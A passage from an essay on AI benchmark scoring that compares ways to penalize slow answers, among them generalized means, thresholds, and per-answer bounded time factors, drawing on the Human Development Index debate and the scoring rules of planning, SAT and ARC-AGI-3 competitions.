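A generous estimate would treat the whole algorithmic gain, a factor of three per year, as a reduction in latency. A thousandfold gap in speed would then close in 6.3 years instead of three or four. The slow expert would catch up with people in about 12.6 years and the thousand-year system, with its *r* of 526 million, in about 18. But this assumes that the trend lasts well over a decade and that every improvement shortens the wait. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed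 fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the progress came from solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. ARC Prize's factor of 390 is a ratio of costs, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 Pro was any faster than the o3 preview.

Suppose the price of computation falls a thousandfold but its speed doesn't change. GPT-6 Astra's solution to problem 126 in the benchmark run, which cost $247 and took 16 hours, would then cost 25 cents and still take 16 hours. The lower price would help a mathematician, but an air traffic controller couldn't wait that long. The argument from falling costs is therefore a good reason to record slow results, with their costs and times, but not to give them full marks in a total score. The argument is weakest for a system like the slow expert, whose answers cost about $4 each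 on the earlier assumptions. Price was never its main obstacle, and at less than a cent each its answers would still take 1.9 years.

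## Geometric means, minimum scores and thresholds in place of a sum

In the AGI score, extreme slowness can lower the total by at most ten points. If a slow result should get some credit but not full marks, the scoring rule needs to allow a larger deduction for extreme slowness. A designer could use a stricter average, such as the geometric mean, or require a minimum score in every ability before counting any total.

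### One family of averages

If a system scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another, its ordinary average, or *arithmetic mean*, is 62.5. The *geometric mean*, the square root of 100 × 25, is 50. The *harmonic mean*, 1 divided by the average of 1/100 and 1/25, is 40. The minimum score is 25.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, treats all four as members of one family, the *generalized means*:

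*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls compensability, or how much a strong score can make up for a weak one. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* falls towards minus infinity.

Fourati doesn't choose a single exponent. He thinks that the arithmetic mean hides catastrophic weaknesses, but that the harmonic mean can collapse on any uneven profile and the minimum changes only when the weakest ability improves. So he averages over every exponent from −1 to 1:

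area score = ½ × ∫ *M*ₚ d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1.

This is the area under the curve of *M*ₚ, divided by the width of the range. He applied it to the ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean | *p* = −0.5 | Harmonic mean | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

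(Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5 a total of 57.)

Most of GPT-5's drop comes from a single zero, for long-term memory storage. Fourati also imagines a successor that scores 30 on that ability and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would rise only three points, to 61, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to 55 and its area score from 24 to 55.

He argues that the area score is more realistic because it is closer to results on hard reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and these results are closer to the model's area score of 24 than to its arithmetic mean of 58. This is weak evidence, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human ability are different scales, and an easier set of puzzles would have favoured the arithmetic mean.

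### Nine perfect scores and a zero

The system in jagrsw's objection scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on speed. Its arithmetic mean is 90. Its geometric mean would be 0, because any product that includes a zero is zero, and its harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. To avoid this, Fourati sets a floor of 0.000001 and raises any lower score to it. The table shows the effect of other floors.

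| Floor, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 90 | 16 | 0 | 37 |
| 0.0001 | 90 | 25 | 0 | 38 |
| 0.001 | 90 | 32 | 0 | 39 |
| 1 | 90 | 63 | 9 | 56 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 77 |

The system is the same in every row. With the smallest floor its geometric mean ties with GPT-5's, and with a floor of 1 it is four times as high.

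Even Fourati's floor of 0.000001 is ambiguous. His main formula applies it to scores from 0 to 100, but an appendix applies it to scores from 0 to 1, as in the table's second row. Only the appendix version reproduces his geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, since the main formula would give about 10.

He suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. That is sensible, but it implies a much larger floor. With ten pass-or-fail speed tests, the smallest speed score above zero is 10 out of 100. With a floor of 10, the geometric mean is 79, so it no longer penalizes a very low speed score much.

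The area score is steadier, at least for the smaller floors. But for this system it can't fall below about 36, however small the floor, because the nine perfect scores always earn credit at exponents between 0 and 1. Extreme slowness can therefore lower the score by at most 64 points instead of 10, and jagrsw could make the same complaint about the new limit. The score also depends on the range of exponents. If the range were only 0 to 1, the system would get 73.

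A more serious problem is that a system only 10% slower than an adult on every speed test also gets a zero. It loses ten points under a sum, which is already harsh, and 84 under a geometric mean with the smallest floor.

The result also depends on how the tests are grouped. When Fourati takes a geometric mean *within* speed as well, GPT-5's speed score falls from 30 out of 100 to 0.01, although it passed three of the ten tests. Its reasoning score falls from 70 to 5 because of a zero on one test that contributes a single point to the AGI score.

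Low scores above zero can also dominate the result. Fourati also collects the results of four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower harmonic mean (10.8 against 16.8). Much of the gap in harmonic means comes from one mathematics contest, on which Claude scored 1.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%. If Claude had also scored 1.0%, its harmonic mean would have been 12.3. A 0.6-point difference on a test that both models almost completely failed is a poor reason to rank one above the other.

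### A speed score that never reaches zero

A designer can avoid the floor by scoring speed as 1/*r*, where *r* is the slowdown factor. This number gets smaller as a system slows down, but it never reaches zero. If *A* is the score on everything else and speed gets a tenth of the weight, the geometric total for a system no faster than a person is

*S* = *A*^0.9 × (1/*r*)^0.1.

This is clearly better than a sum in two respects. A system that answers instantly but is always wrong scores zero, since *A* is zero. The penalty for slowness is also unlimited, so a busy-beaver delay brings the total arbitrarily close to zero.

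The trouble is how slowly it gets there. For a system that gets everything else right:

| Slowdown factor *r* | Time for a one-minute question | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 minutes | 93% |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 25% |
| 526,000,000 | 1,000 years | 13% |
| 10^20 | 190 trillion years | 1% |

The slow expert from the earlier comparison still gets 25%. Each further factor of ten removes about a fifth of what is left.

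To bring the slow expert down to 1%, the designer has to raise the exponent on speed to a third, but then a system that takes two minutes instead of one loses 21% of its score. That seems far too much for a delay that many users wouldn't mind. A power of *r* takes away the same percentage whenever *r* doubles, whether from one minute to two or from a thousand years to two thousand. But people who care about a deadline usually care a great deal about some doublings and not at all about others.

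### What happened to the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme made a similar change in 2010. Its Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person into one number for each country. Until then the HDI was an arithmetic mean, and critics complained that a country could make up for short lives with high incomes. The UN's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* describes the new version, a geometric mean of three scores between 0 and 1:

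HDI = (*life* × *education* × *income*)^(1/3).

China's scores, for example, were 0.847, 0.589 and 0.584. Their geometric mean is 0.663 and their arithmetic mean is 0.673, so the change hardly matters for a country with fairly balanced scores.

The choice of minimum income had a large effect on Zimbabwe's Human Development Index (HDI). The income score compares a country's income, on a logarithmic scale, with a minimum of $163 a year, the lowest any country had recorded. Zimbabwe's income was $176, so its income score was about 0.01, and its HDI was 0.14, the lowest in the world. If the UN had set the minimum at $100, Zimbabwe's HDI would have been about 0.27.

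Martin Ravallion, who then directed research at the World Bank, calculated in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?* what the country would have needed to reach the HDI of the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Any one of these would have been enough: a life expectancy of 154 years instead of 47, 41 years of schooling, or an income of $240.

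The same arithmetic implies a price for a year of life. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that Zimbabwe's score would rise if the country lost a year of life expectancy but gained 52 cents of income per person. In the richest countries, the corresponding sum was about $9,000.

In *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa*, Francisco Rodríguez, head of research for the UN's report, defended the new formula. He pointed out that under the old arithmetic mean, the value of better health didn't depend on how bad health already was. A country that has just suffered an epidemic ought to care more about health than before, and an arithmetic mean can't reflect this. He also denied that the index puts a price on life, since it measures how much each dimension contributes to what people can do. NYU DRI's *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010) complained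 that the change made Africa look worse. Rodríguez answered that it lowered Africa's average from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world's.

Rodríguez is right that a weakness can deserve extra weight, but that leaves open how much. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agreed that the old formula was flawed but wanted to replace it with an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which gives more weight to gains at low levels and then adds the dimensions. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices make more sensible tradeoffs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. Such indices wouldn't help with an extremely slow system. Under one such rule, which takes the square root of each score before averaging, a system with nine perfect scores and a zero for speed would still average 0.9.

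Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, recommends going back to the arithmetic mean. He imagines a country with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0. If the first score rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean goes from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at zero. He also finds it unacceptable to value an extra year of life less because the people living it are poor.

Anand's arithmetic applies to AI, but the moral objection doesn't, because nobody wrongs a language model by giving its mathematics a low weight. Take the system with nine perfect scores and a zero for speed, using a floor of 0.000001, and suppose its mathematics score were only 50. Raising that score to 100 would lift the geometric mean from about 15 to 16, while raising speed from 0 to 1 would lift it from about 15 to 59. A company that wanted a better total would have good reason to ignore mathematics and make the system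 very slightly faster.

### Minimum scores and thresholds

The simplest strict rule is to use only the lowest of the ten scores as the total. This needs no floor, and a system with a zero for speed gets a total of zero. But the other nine scores then have no effect on the total. A system with nine perfect scores and a 20 would rank below one that scored 21 on everything.

A threshold requirement keeps the total but makes it conditional. For example, an evaluator could accept a system's total only if *r* is at most 10. The slow expert then fails, however accurate it is and however the scores are weighted. Systems that pass are still compared by their totals.

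*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains that such a rule is appropriate when the intended use has a bottleneck or a red line, because a high score on one measure should not offset a low score on another. If a system for legal work cites a source that nobody can find, its skill with numbers doesn't make up for that. Similarly, a self-driving car has a longest acceptable reaction time, which engineers can work out from its speed and brakes.

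A general intelligence test has no physical constraint, like a car's braking distance, to determine where the time limit should be. If the limit on *r* is 10, a system that takes 9 minutes and 59 seconds on a one-minute question keeps its whole score but would lose all of it by taking two seconds longer, a difference no user would notice. The result also depends on how a company serves its model. A 14-fold speedup like the one OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol would cut an unchanged model's *r* from 100 to about 7, which is under the limit.

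Luck matters more as the number of requirements grows. If a system has an independent 90% chance of passing each of ten tests, it passes all ten only 35% of the time.

Requirements in many abilities are also harder to meet than they sound. One of the hypothetical systems that Burnell and colleagues describe scores above the human median on all ten of their faculties. That sounds like an ordinary person. But if the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in eleven. So most people would fail a test of general intelligence that required this, and a system that failed it could still be more capable than most people. (To be fair, Burnell and colleagues use it to describe a profile, not to define AGI.)

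Any threshold, including the 100% that the AGI score requires, leaves out how close a system is to passing. If engineers reduced a system's *r* from a million to a hundred, its wait on a one-minute question would fall from 1.9 years to under two hours, but it would still fail. Evaluators can report the measurements beside the verdict, which is good practice, but then the measurements provide most of the information.

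### A harmless weakness and a fatal one

All these averages treat the ten abilities alike. Suppose one system scores 100 on everything except speed, and another scores 100 on everything except long-term memory storage. If their low scores are equal, the two systems have the same arithmetic mean, geometric mean, area score and minimum. The first could be a brilliant mathematician that takes years to answer, which would still suit someone who wants a proof and can wait. But the second may be useless to someone who needs an assistant for a year, because it would have to relearn its user's business in every conversation.

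Fourati argues that a system that fails completely at an ability such as memory or perception can't be general, whatever its average score, because mental abilities depend on one another. Part of his evidence is that slow processing limits reasoning in people. But running a program on a slower chip delays its reasoning without changing its conclusions, so this evidence doesn't apply to slow hardware. His argument applies much better to memory, because a system that can't store what it learns will get later answers wrong.

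The claim about perception is hard to believe even when applied to people. A blind person would score zero for visual processing, and with the smallest floor her geometric mean could be at most 16. The maximum for someone both deaf and blind would be 2.5. Either could be an outstanding scientist. Fourati could reply that a fair examiner would adapt the tests, perhaps by using touch instead of sight. But examiners also adapt tests for slow candidates by giving them extra time, so there is a case for giving the thousand-year system extra time too.

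Weighting abilities differently is a poor remedy in a geometric mean. Without a floor, a zero on any ability makes the total zero, even if that ability has only 1% of the weight. With a floor of 0.000001, a zero on an ability with 1% of the weight leaves a total of 83, and a zero on one with 10% leaves 16. The weights can then separate a harmless weakness from a fatal one, but the size of the gap depends on the floor.

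A designer could instead set minimum scores only for the abilities a general mind needs. That would handle the amnesiac well, but designers would still disagree about whether to include speed, depending on whether they agree with Dennett or think a slow mind is no less intelligent. Even a designer who takes no side has to know what the system's answers will be used for. A week's delay is harmless for an open conjecture but fatal for a patient in an emergency room, so a single speed score for the whole system can't fit both uses.

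## Scoring rules that multiply each answer by a bounded time factor

A designer who doesn't want one speed score for the whole system can discount each answer separately, according to how late it arrives. The value of an answer is then

value = *x* × *g*(*r*),

where *x* is its correctness, from 0 to 1, and *r* is the slowdown factor on that question. The *bounded time factor* *g* equals 1 as long as the system is no slower than the reference time, and falls towards 0 as *r* grows. The score for *N* questions is the average value:

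*S* = (1/*N*) × Σ *x*ᵢ × *g*(*r*ᵢ).

One possible factor is

*g*(*r*) = 1 − log *r* / log 1,000

for *r* between 1 and 1,000, with *g* = 1 for anything faster and *g* = 0 for anything slower. A right answer earns 1 at the reference time, 0.67 if it takes ten times as long, 0.33 at a hundred times and nothing at a million times.

This rule has several properties that a sum lacks:

- A slow enough system scores close to zero, however accurate it is. In a capped sum, slowness could only remove the weight given to speed.
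- A late answer loses its own value and nothing more. With an uncapped penalty, one very late answer could wipe out all the others.
- A wrong answer is worth nothing at any speed, because zero times anything is zero.
- A system can't gain by waiting, because *g* never rises.

Jagrsw's machine, which would get about 82 points in the AGI score, gets zero under this rule. A system that takes 10% longer than an adult on every question keeps 98.6% of its score, whereas in the AGI score it loses all ten of its points for speed.

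The rule also limits how long evaluators have to wait. With the factor above, an answer earns nothing after 1,000 times the reference time, or about 17 hours for a one-minute question. Two evaluators who test the same system therefore can't get different totals just because one is more patient.

### Discounting each answer before averaging

The score depends on whether the designer calculates *g* for each answer or from the average *r*. Suppose a system answers 100 questions correctly, 99 of them at *r* = 1 and the last at *r* = 1,000,000. Its average *r* is about 10,000. If the designer calculates *g* from this average, the system scores zero, although 99 of its answers arrived on time. If she discounts each answer separately, the system loses one point out of 100.

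Using the median *r* would cause the opposite problem, because the median stays at 1 even if 49 of the 100 answers take a million times too long.

Multiplying average correctness by an average time factor also fails to separate the two gambles that no additive score could tell apart. In the first, a system gets 50 questions right on time and the other 50 wrong and far too late. In the second, a system gets 50 right but far too late and 50 wrong on time. Both systems have an average correctness of 0.5 and an average time factor of 0.5, so each scores 0.25. Multiplying each answer's correctness by its time factor before averaging gives the first system 0.5 and the second zero, because the second never gave a right answer in time.

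Discounting each answer also prevents a system from getting an AGI score of 100% while taking a thousand years over each competition algebra problem, provided the time factor applies to those problems. The system then gets no credit for them.

### Three curves

A designer still has to choose the shape of *g*. This table compares a hard deadline at ten times the reference time, an exponential curve that reaches one half at that same time, and the logarithmic curve.

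| *r* | Time for a one-minute question | Hard deadline | Exponential | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 11 minutes | 0 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 1.7 hours | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hard deadline is the easiest to explain, but it treats ten minutes and eleven minutes as completely different. The exponential curve avoids this jump, but it falls so quickly after its halfway point that an answer after 1.7 hours is worth almost as little as one after 1.9 years. The logarithmic curve subtracts a third of full credit for each tenfold increase in time, so it still separates systems whose speeds differ by factors of ten or a hundred. But it eventually reaches zero, so the slow expert and the thousand-year system both get no credit, although the thousand-year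 system is 526 times slower.

The three invented systems from the discussion of additive scores come out like this:

| System | Accuracy | *r* | Time factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Slow expert | 1.0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Fast mediocre | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.60 |

All three curves give these scores. The ranking is much less sensitive to the designer's choices than it was with an uncapped penalty, where the slow expert ranked first or last depending on a constant. If the logarithmic curve reached zero at a billion instead of a thousand, the slow expert would score 0.33 and still come last. It would overtake the fast mediocre system only if the curve gave some credit to answers nearly two billion years late.

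### Where the time factor comes from

Someone who would gladly wait two years for an expert's answer may reject this ranking because she values late answers differently than the designer does. Decision theory has a way of measuring that value.

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, AI researchers including Eric Horvitz studied *time-dependent utility*, which is the value of an outcome as a function of when it happens. A treatment that would save a patient now may do little for her in an hour. If a wrong answer is worth nothing at any time, the time factor is a ratio of two such values:

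*g*(*t*) = value of a right answer after time *t* / value of a right answer at once.

A tester can find this ratio by offering a choice. Suppose a doctor can either get a correct diagnosis in an hour for certain, or gamble on getting a correct diagnosis now with probability *p* and no diagnosis otherwise. If she is indifferent between the two when *p* is 0.6, *g* is 0.6 for a one-hour delay.

The time factor can also express uncertainty about a deadline. Let *D* be the latest useful moment, as a multiple of the reference time. If the tester doesn't know *D*, the expected value of a right answer at *r* is the probability that *D* hasn't passed yet:

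*g*(*r*) = *P*(*D* ≥ *r*).

Each curve then corresponds to a belief about deadlines. The hard deadline fits a tester who is certain that *D* is 10. The exponential curve fits a question that has the same chance of becoming pointless in every minute after the reference time, such as a query from a customer who might hang up at any moment. The logarithmic curve fits a tester who thinks *D* is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. That belief is reasonable for someone who knows little about how people will use the system, which is usually true of someone writing a general test.

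Multiplication is wrong for the idle factory, where the designer should subtract the cost of the delay instead.

The other half of the theory describes what a system gains by taking longer. In 1988 Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the *anytime algorithm*, a program that returns the best answer it has found so far whenever someone stops it. Its *performance profile* gives the expected quality *Q*(*t*) of the answer after each amount of time *t*. Shlomo Zilberstein later studied how to use these profiles to combine such programs into larger systems. The best time to stop is when *Q*(*t*) × *g*(*t*) is highest.

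GPT-6 Astra's five effort levels form a rough performance profile. This table multiplies the index scores given earlier by exponential factors with different half-lives, using the average minutes per task:

| Effort | Minutes per task | Index score | Value halves every 10 minutes | Every hour | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 | 43 | **34.7** | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| Medium | 6.6 | 52 | 32.9 | 48.2 | 51.8 |
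| High | 8.0 | 55 | 31.6 | **50.1** | 54.8 |
| Extra high | 9.4 | 55 | 28.7 | 49.3 | 54.8 |
| Maximum | 19.2 | 57 | 15.1 | 45.7 | **56.5** |

The numbers are only illustrative, because they come from applying the discount to an average time instead of to each answer. Still, the best setting changes from low to high to maximum as the user becomes more patient. A system that is given *g* and can choose its own effort could therefore score higher than one that always uses maximum effort, even on the same chip.

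### Rules that competitions use

The International Planning Competition has used almost the same logarithmic curve since 2018. Its entrants are planners, programs that look for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Fišer and Pommerening (2023), in *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, give the score in the "agile" track for a plan found after *t* seconds as

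1 − log *t* / log 300,

with full marks for anything within the first second. A plan earns 0.60 after ten seconds, 0.50 after about 17 and 0.19 after 100. After five minutes it earns nothing.

The competition introduced the track in 2014 to "simulate" the use of planning in a real environment, according to the track description in *Sequential Agile*. The first scoring rule used a reference time. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019) explains that the newer rule uses no reference time and puts more emphasis on finding a plan quickly.

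The timed score changes who wins. In 2023 the agile track used the same tasks as a track that scored the quality of plans. The planner Scorpion Maidu had the highest total for quality, but its agile version came sixth. DecStar won the agile prize, while its other version came ninth for quality. (Both rankings include a baseline planner, which beat DecStar in the agile track by 40.28 to 40.25.)

The SAT Competition tests programs that determine whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Its *Competition Tracks* defines a program's PAR-2 score as the sum of its running times, plus twice the time limit for each problem it fails to solve. The main track's limit is 5,000 seconds, so each failure adds 10,000 seconds to the score, and the program with the lowest score wins.

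This looks like an additive penalty, but it is a bounded time factor in disguise. Give each problem solved in *t* seconds a value of 1 − *t*/10,000, and each failure a value of 0. The average PAR-2 time is then

10,000 × (1 − average value),

so both methods rank the programs identically. A solution just before the limit is worth 0.5, and one just after it is worth nothing. Suppose one program solves 100 problems in 4,000 seconds each, while another solves 70 almost instantly and fails on 30. Their totals are 400,000 and 300,000 seconds, so the second wins despite solving 30 fewer problems. The competition also requires main-track programs to supply certificates for their answers, so a program can't do well by guessing quickly.

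DARPA, the US military's research agency, used a similar factor in a contest for systems that find and repair security flaws in software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that the factor gave full points for an immediate submission and half for one at the last minute. A repair earned three to six points and a proof that a flaw existed earned one to two, so even a last-minute repair earned more than an immediate proof.

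To discourage careless submissions, DARPA multiplied each system's total on a challenge by a second factor for accuracy. A system with 50% accuracy lost 6% of its points, and one with 40% accuracy lost 13%. The organisers kept the penalty for small inaccuracies negligible to encourage teams to explore new techniques.

Other organisers prefer a hard deadline. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for AI-designed optimisation algorithms that starts in January 2027. Algorithms have 10 seconds, 60 seconds or five minutes per problem instance, depending on the problem. A solution within the limit is scored only on quality. Time only breaks ties between teams with exactly equal scores, so any advantage in quality outweighs any advantage in speed. In the tie-breaker, a failure counts as having used all the available time, however quickly it occurred.

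### What to do about fast mistakes

A wrong answer earns nothing under the product rule, but guessing can still score higher than working out the correct answer slowly. On a question with two options, an immediate guess is right half of the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. A system that works out the answer correctly but takes 100 times the reference time earns 0.33.

Psychologists met this problem in timed tests for people, and some of them deduct points for mistakes. The *signed residual time* rule comes from *Speed-accuracy response models* (2012), by Maris and van der Maas. For a time limit *d* and a response time *T*, the score is

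*s* = (2*X* − 1)(*d* − *T*),

where *X* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer adds the remaining time to the score and a wrong answer subtracts it. *A Solution to the Measurement Problem in the Idiographic Approach* gives an example with a limit of 20 seconds. A right answer after 8 seconds earns 12 points, while a mistake after 5 seconds costs 15. A mistake after 19 seconds would cost only one.

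Under this rule, an immediate guess between two options gains or loses 20 points, so guessing earns nothing on average. Someone who needs 12 seconds to find the right answer earns 8 points, so they do better by thinking. If wrong answers lost no points, guessing would earn 10 points on average, more than they would earn by thinking.

The rule suits an arithmetic exercise better than a general test. A child who has no idea of the answer does best to let the clock run out. Slowness alone can't bring a system's total below zero, but a quick system with accuracy below 50% gets a negative total, even on hard open-ended questions where nobody could guess the answer.

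Designers of AI tests can make a smaller correction by scoring a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with *k* options as −1/(*k* − 1) instead of 0 before multiplying by the time factor *g*. A random guess then averages zero at any speed. Open-ended questions don't need this correction.

*Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on reading performance of second grade children* describes a German reading test on which a right answer earned the time left and a wrong one earned zero rather than a negative score. To deal with guesses, the researchers treated the fastest 5% of responses as missing. They set the time limit so that only the slowest 0.5% of responses exceeded it, and treated those as missing too. This is a sensible way to clean data from children, but a test of AI should give late answers zero instead. Otherwise a system that was usually late could get a good average from its few prompt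 answers.

People respond differently to a timed rule. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2020), in *Accounting for individual differences in speed*, studied data from 3,099 users of Math Garden, a practice site that applies signed residual time to children's sums. The site shows a pile of coins that shrinks as time passes, so the children know how much they lose by waiting. Even so, some were consistently faster than the model predicted from their ability, and others consistently slower. Tijmstra and Bolsinova suggest that cautious children wait too long and risk-takers answer too soon. Both get lower scores than they could, so the score partly measures their attitude to risk.

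Effort settings create the same difficulty for AI systems. A model might score badly because its user chose maximum effort on a test with short deadlines. Evaluators should therefore announce *g* in advance and let developers choose the setting, or test several settings and report the score for each.

### ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses a bounded factor for efficiency, but it measures efficiency in actions instead of seconds. The player has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI system needs *a*, the level score is

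(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap for systems that beat the baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The designers squared the ratio because they thought half the credit was too much for twice the actions.

The paper's formula, min(1.15, *h*/*a*)², applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 132%. But the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scorer, gives the formula as min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²), which matches the text.

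The human baseline is also stricter than an ordinary average. Ten people try each game, and the designers rank those who complete a level by how few actions they needed. The baseline is the upper-median result, which is the third best when four or five people finish. Later levels count for more, and a system can't score above 100% on a whole game.

The official leaderboard stops a system after five times the human number of actions. A system that finished at that point would score about 4%, so stopping it there lowers its score very little. Another advantage of a bounded factor is that the evaluator can calculate the most that further waiting could add to the score.

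*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-3 does not penalize thinking time. In this respect, the benchmark resembles Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. ARC Prize reports the cost of each run on a separate axis, but cost is a poor substitute for latency.

The same formula would penalize extra time harshly. A system that took two minutes on a one-minute question would keep 25% of its score, compared with 90% under the logarithmic curve. Taking an extra minute usually isn't good evidence of confusion, although wasting half of one's moves in a puzzle may be.

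### Who sets the reference time

People take different times over the same task, so any reference time is partly arbitrary. It would be reasonable to copy METR's method of timing skilled professionals. A gentle curve limits how much a bad estimate changes the score. If the reference time is half what it should be, every *r* doubles, and a right answer on the sloping part of the logarithmic curve loses at most 0.10. The same error under a hard deadline could reduce full marks to zero.

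Some questions, such as the open Erdős problems in Epoch AI's benchmark, have no human solution time. The designer then has to choose a time limit directly, as Epoch AI did when it set a limit of 72 hours.

A related complaint is that the factor never goes above 1, so a system that answers in a millisecond gets no more credit than one that answers in exactly the reference time. Removing the limit would be worse. If the logarithmic curve continued above 1, the fast mediocre system would get a time factor of 1.67 and score 1.0, above the human's 0.9, despite getting four questions in ten wrong. ARC-AGI-3 allows a bonus but caps it at 15% per level, because a single lucky shortcut could otherwise distort the average.

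When superhuman speed matters, the designer can shorten the reference time. For a system that prevents collisions, the designer should base it on the distance to the obstacle rather than on an average driver's reaction time.

### Fixed hardware or the system as sold

The SAT Competition runs its main-track programs on the same type of processor with the same amount of memory, so differences in running time come from the programs. Wang and colleagues do this in only one of their two tracks. In the other track, teams use their own machines and any software they like. The organisers never compare the two rankings.

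A third method is to correct for the speed of the machine. *The Agentic Observer Hackathon* (2026) describes a contest for AI systems that schedule a simulated telescope. The organisers regularly timed a fixed piece of work on each computer and divided a program's measured time by the result, so ten seconds on a computer half as fast as the reference machine counted as five. They also counted processor time instead of elapsed time when it was shorter. If an engineer paused an emulation for most of every second, the pauses would add almost nothing to its counted time.

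This correction removes the delays caused by the chip and keeps those caused by the method, so it should appeal to someone who thinks a slow mind is no less intelligent. Someone who agrees with Dennett should prefer the uncorrected time, because a system on an old computer gets no extra time to react when a car brakes.

Commercial language models run on hardware that evaluators don't control, so evaluators can rarely apply the correction and have to score the service as customers receive it. A model with an *r* of 100 on every question would have a time factor of 0.33, and a 14-fold speedup like the one OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol would raise that factor to 0.72. Evaluators should therefore report the date, price and service level with the score, as well as the name of the model.

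### Long tasks need their own curves

A ratio of times puts a minute's work and a month's work on the same scale, although people waiting for results judge the two delays differently. On the logarithmic curve, a system can take up to 17 hours on a one-minute question, or 83 years on a one-month project, before it loses all credit. A project report that arrived after 20 years would still get 0.21, even though it would probably be too late to be useful. The curve is also too generous in conversation, where a reply that takes 20 seconds instead of two gets two-thirds of the credit.

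The obvious remedy is a separate curve for each kind of task. Wang and colleagues already do something like this by giving each problem one of three time limits, depending on its difficulty and field of application. *Characterizing the Manifest Probability Distributions of Three Latent Trait Models* describes signed residual time with a separate time limit for every question. In a general test, the curve for an emergency diagnosis could fall to 0 within an hour, while the curve for an open conjecture could stay at 1 for a century.

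The time factor then reflects how much a delay matters for each question, instead of treating a given delay as equally bad everywhere. However, designers have many more choices to make, and a company could lobby for curves that favor its own model. Publishing the curves before the test makes this harder, but a test made up mostly of conversations will still rank systems differently from one made up mostly of research projects.

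### A slow ability that still matters

A score of zero can mean that a system can't do a task or that it is too slow at it. If a model needs a month to find a serious flaw in a bank's software and a person could find it in half an hour, the model's *r* is about 1,400 and it scores zero, even though an attacker might be willing to wait.

The evaluator should therefore report accuracy without a time limit beside the timed score. This distinguishes the slow expert, which scores 1.0 without a limit and 0.00 with the time factor, from a system that knows nothing, which scores 0.00 on both. If each answer is marked either right or wrong, dividing the timed score by the untimed one gives the average time factor of the right answers. For example, a system that scores 0.8 without a limit and 0.2 with the time factor has an average factor of 0.25 on its right answers.

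The evaluator also has to state how long she waited or what compute budget she allowed. If the hardware caused the delay, she can run the same program on a faster computer to find out what the slow one would eventually have answered.

Publishing the correctness and response time of every answer would be better still, because readers could then apply their own curves. A hospital could use one that falls within minutes, while a bank could use one that stays close to 1 for as long as an attacker might wait. Someone who thinks slowness has no bearing on intelligence could set *g* to 1 everywhere and get the untimed accuracy.
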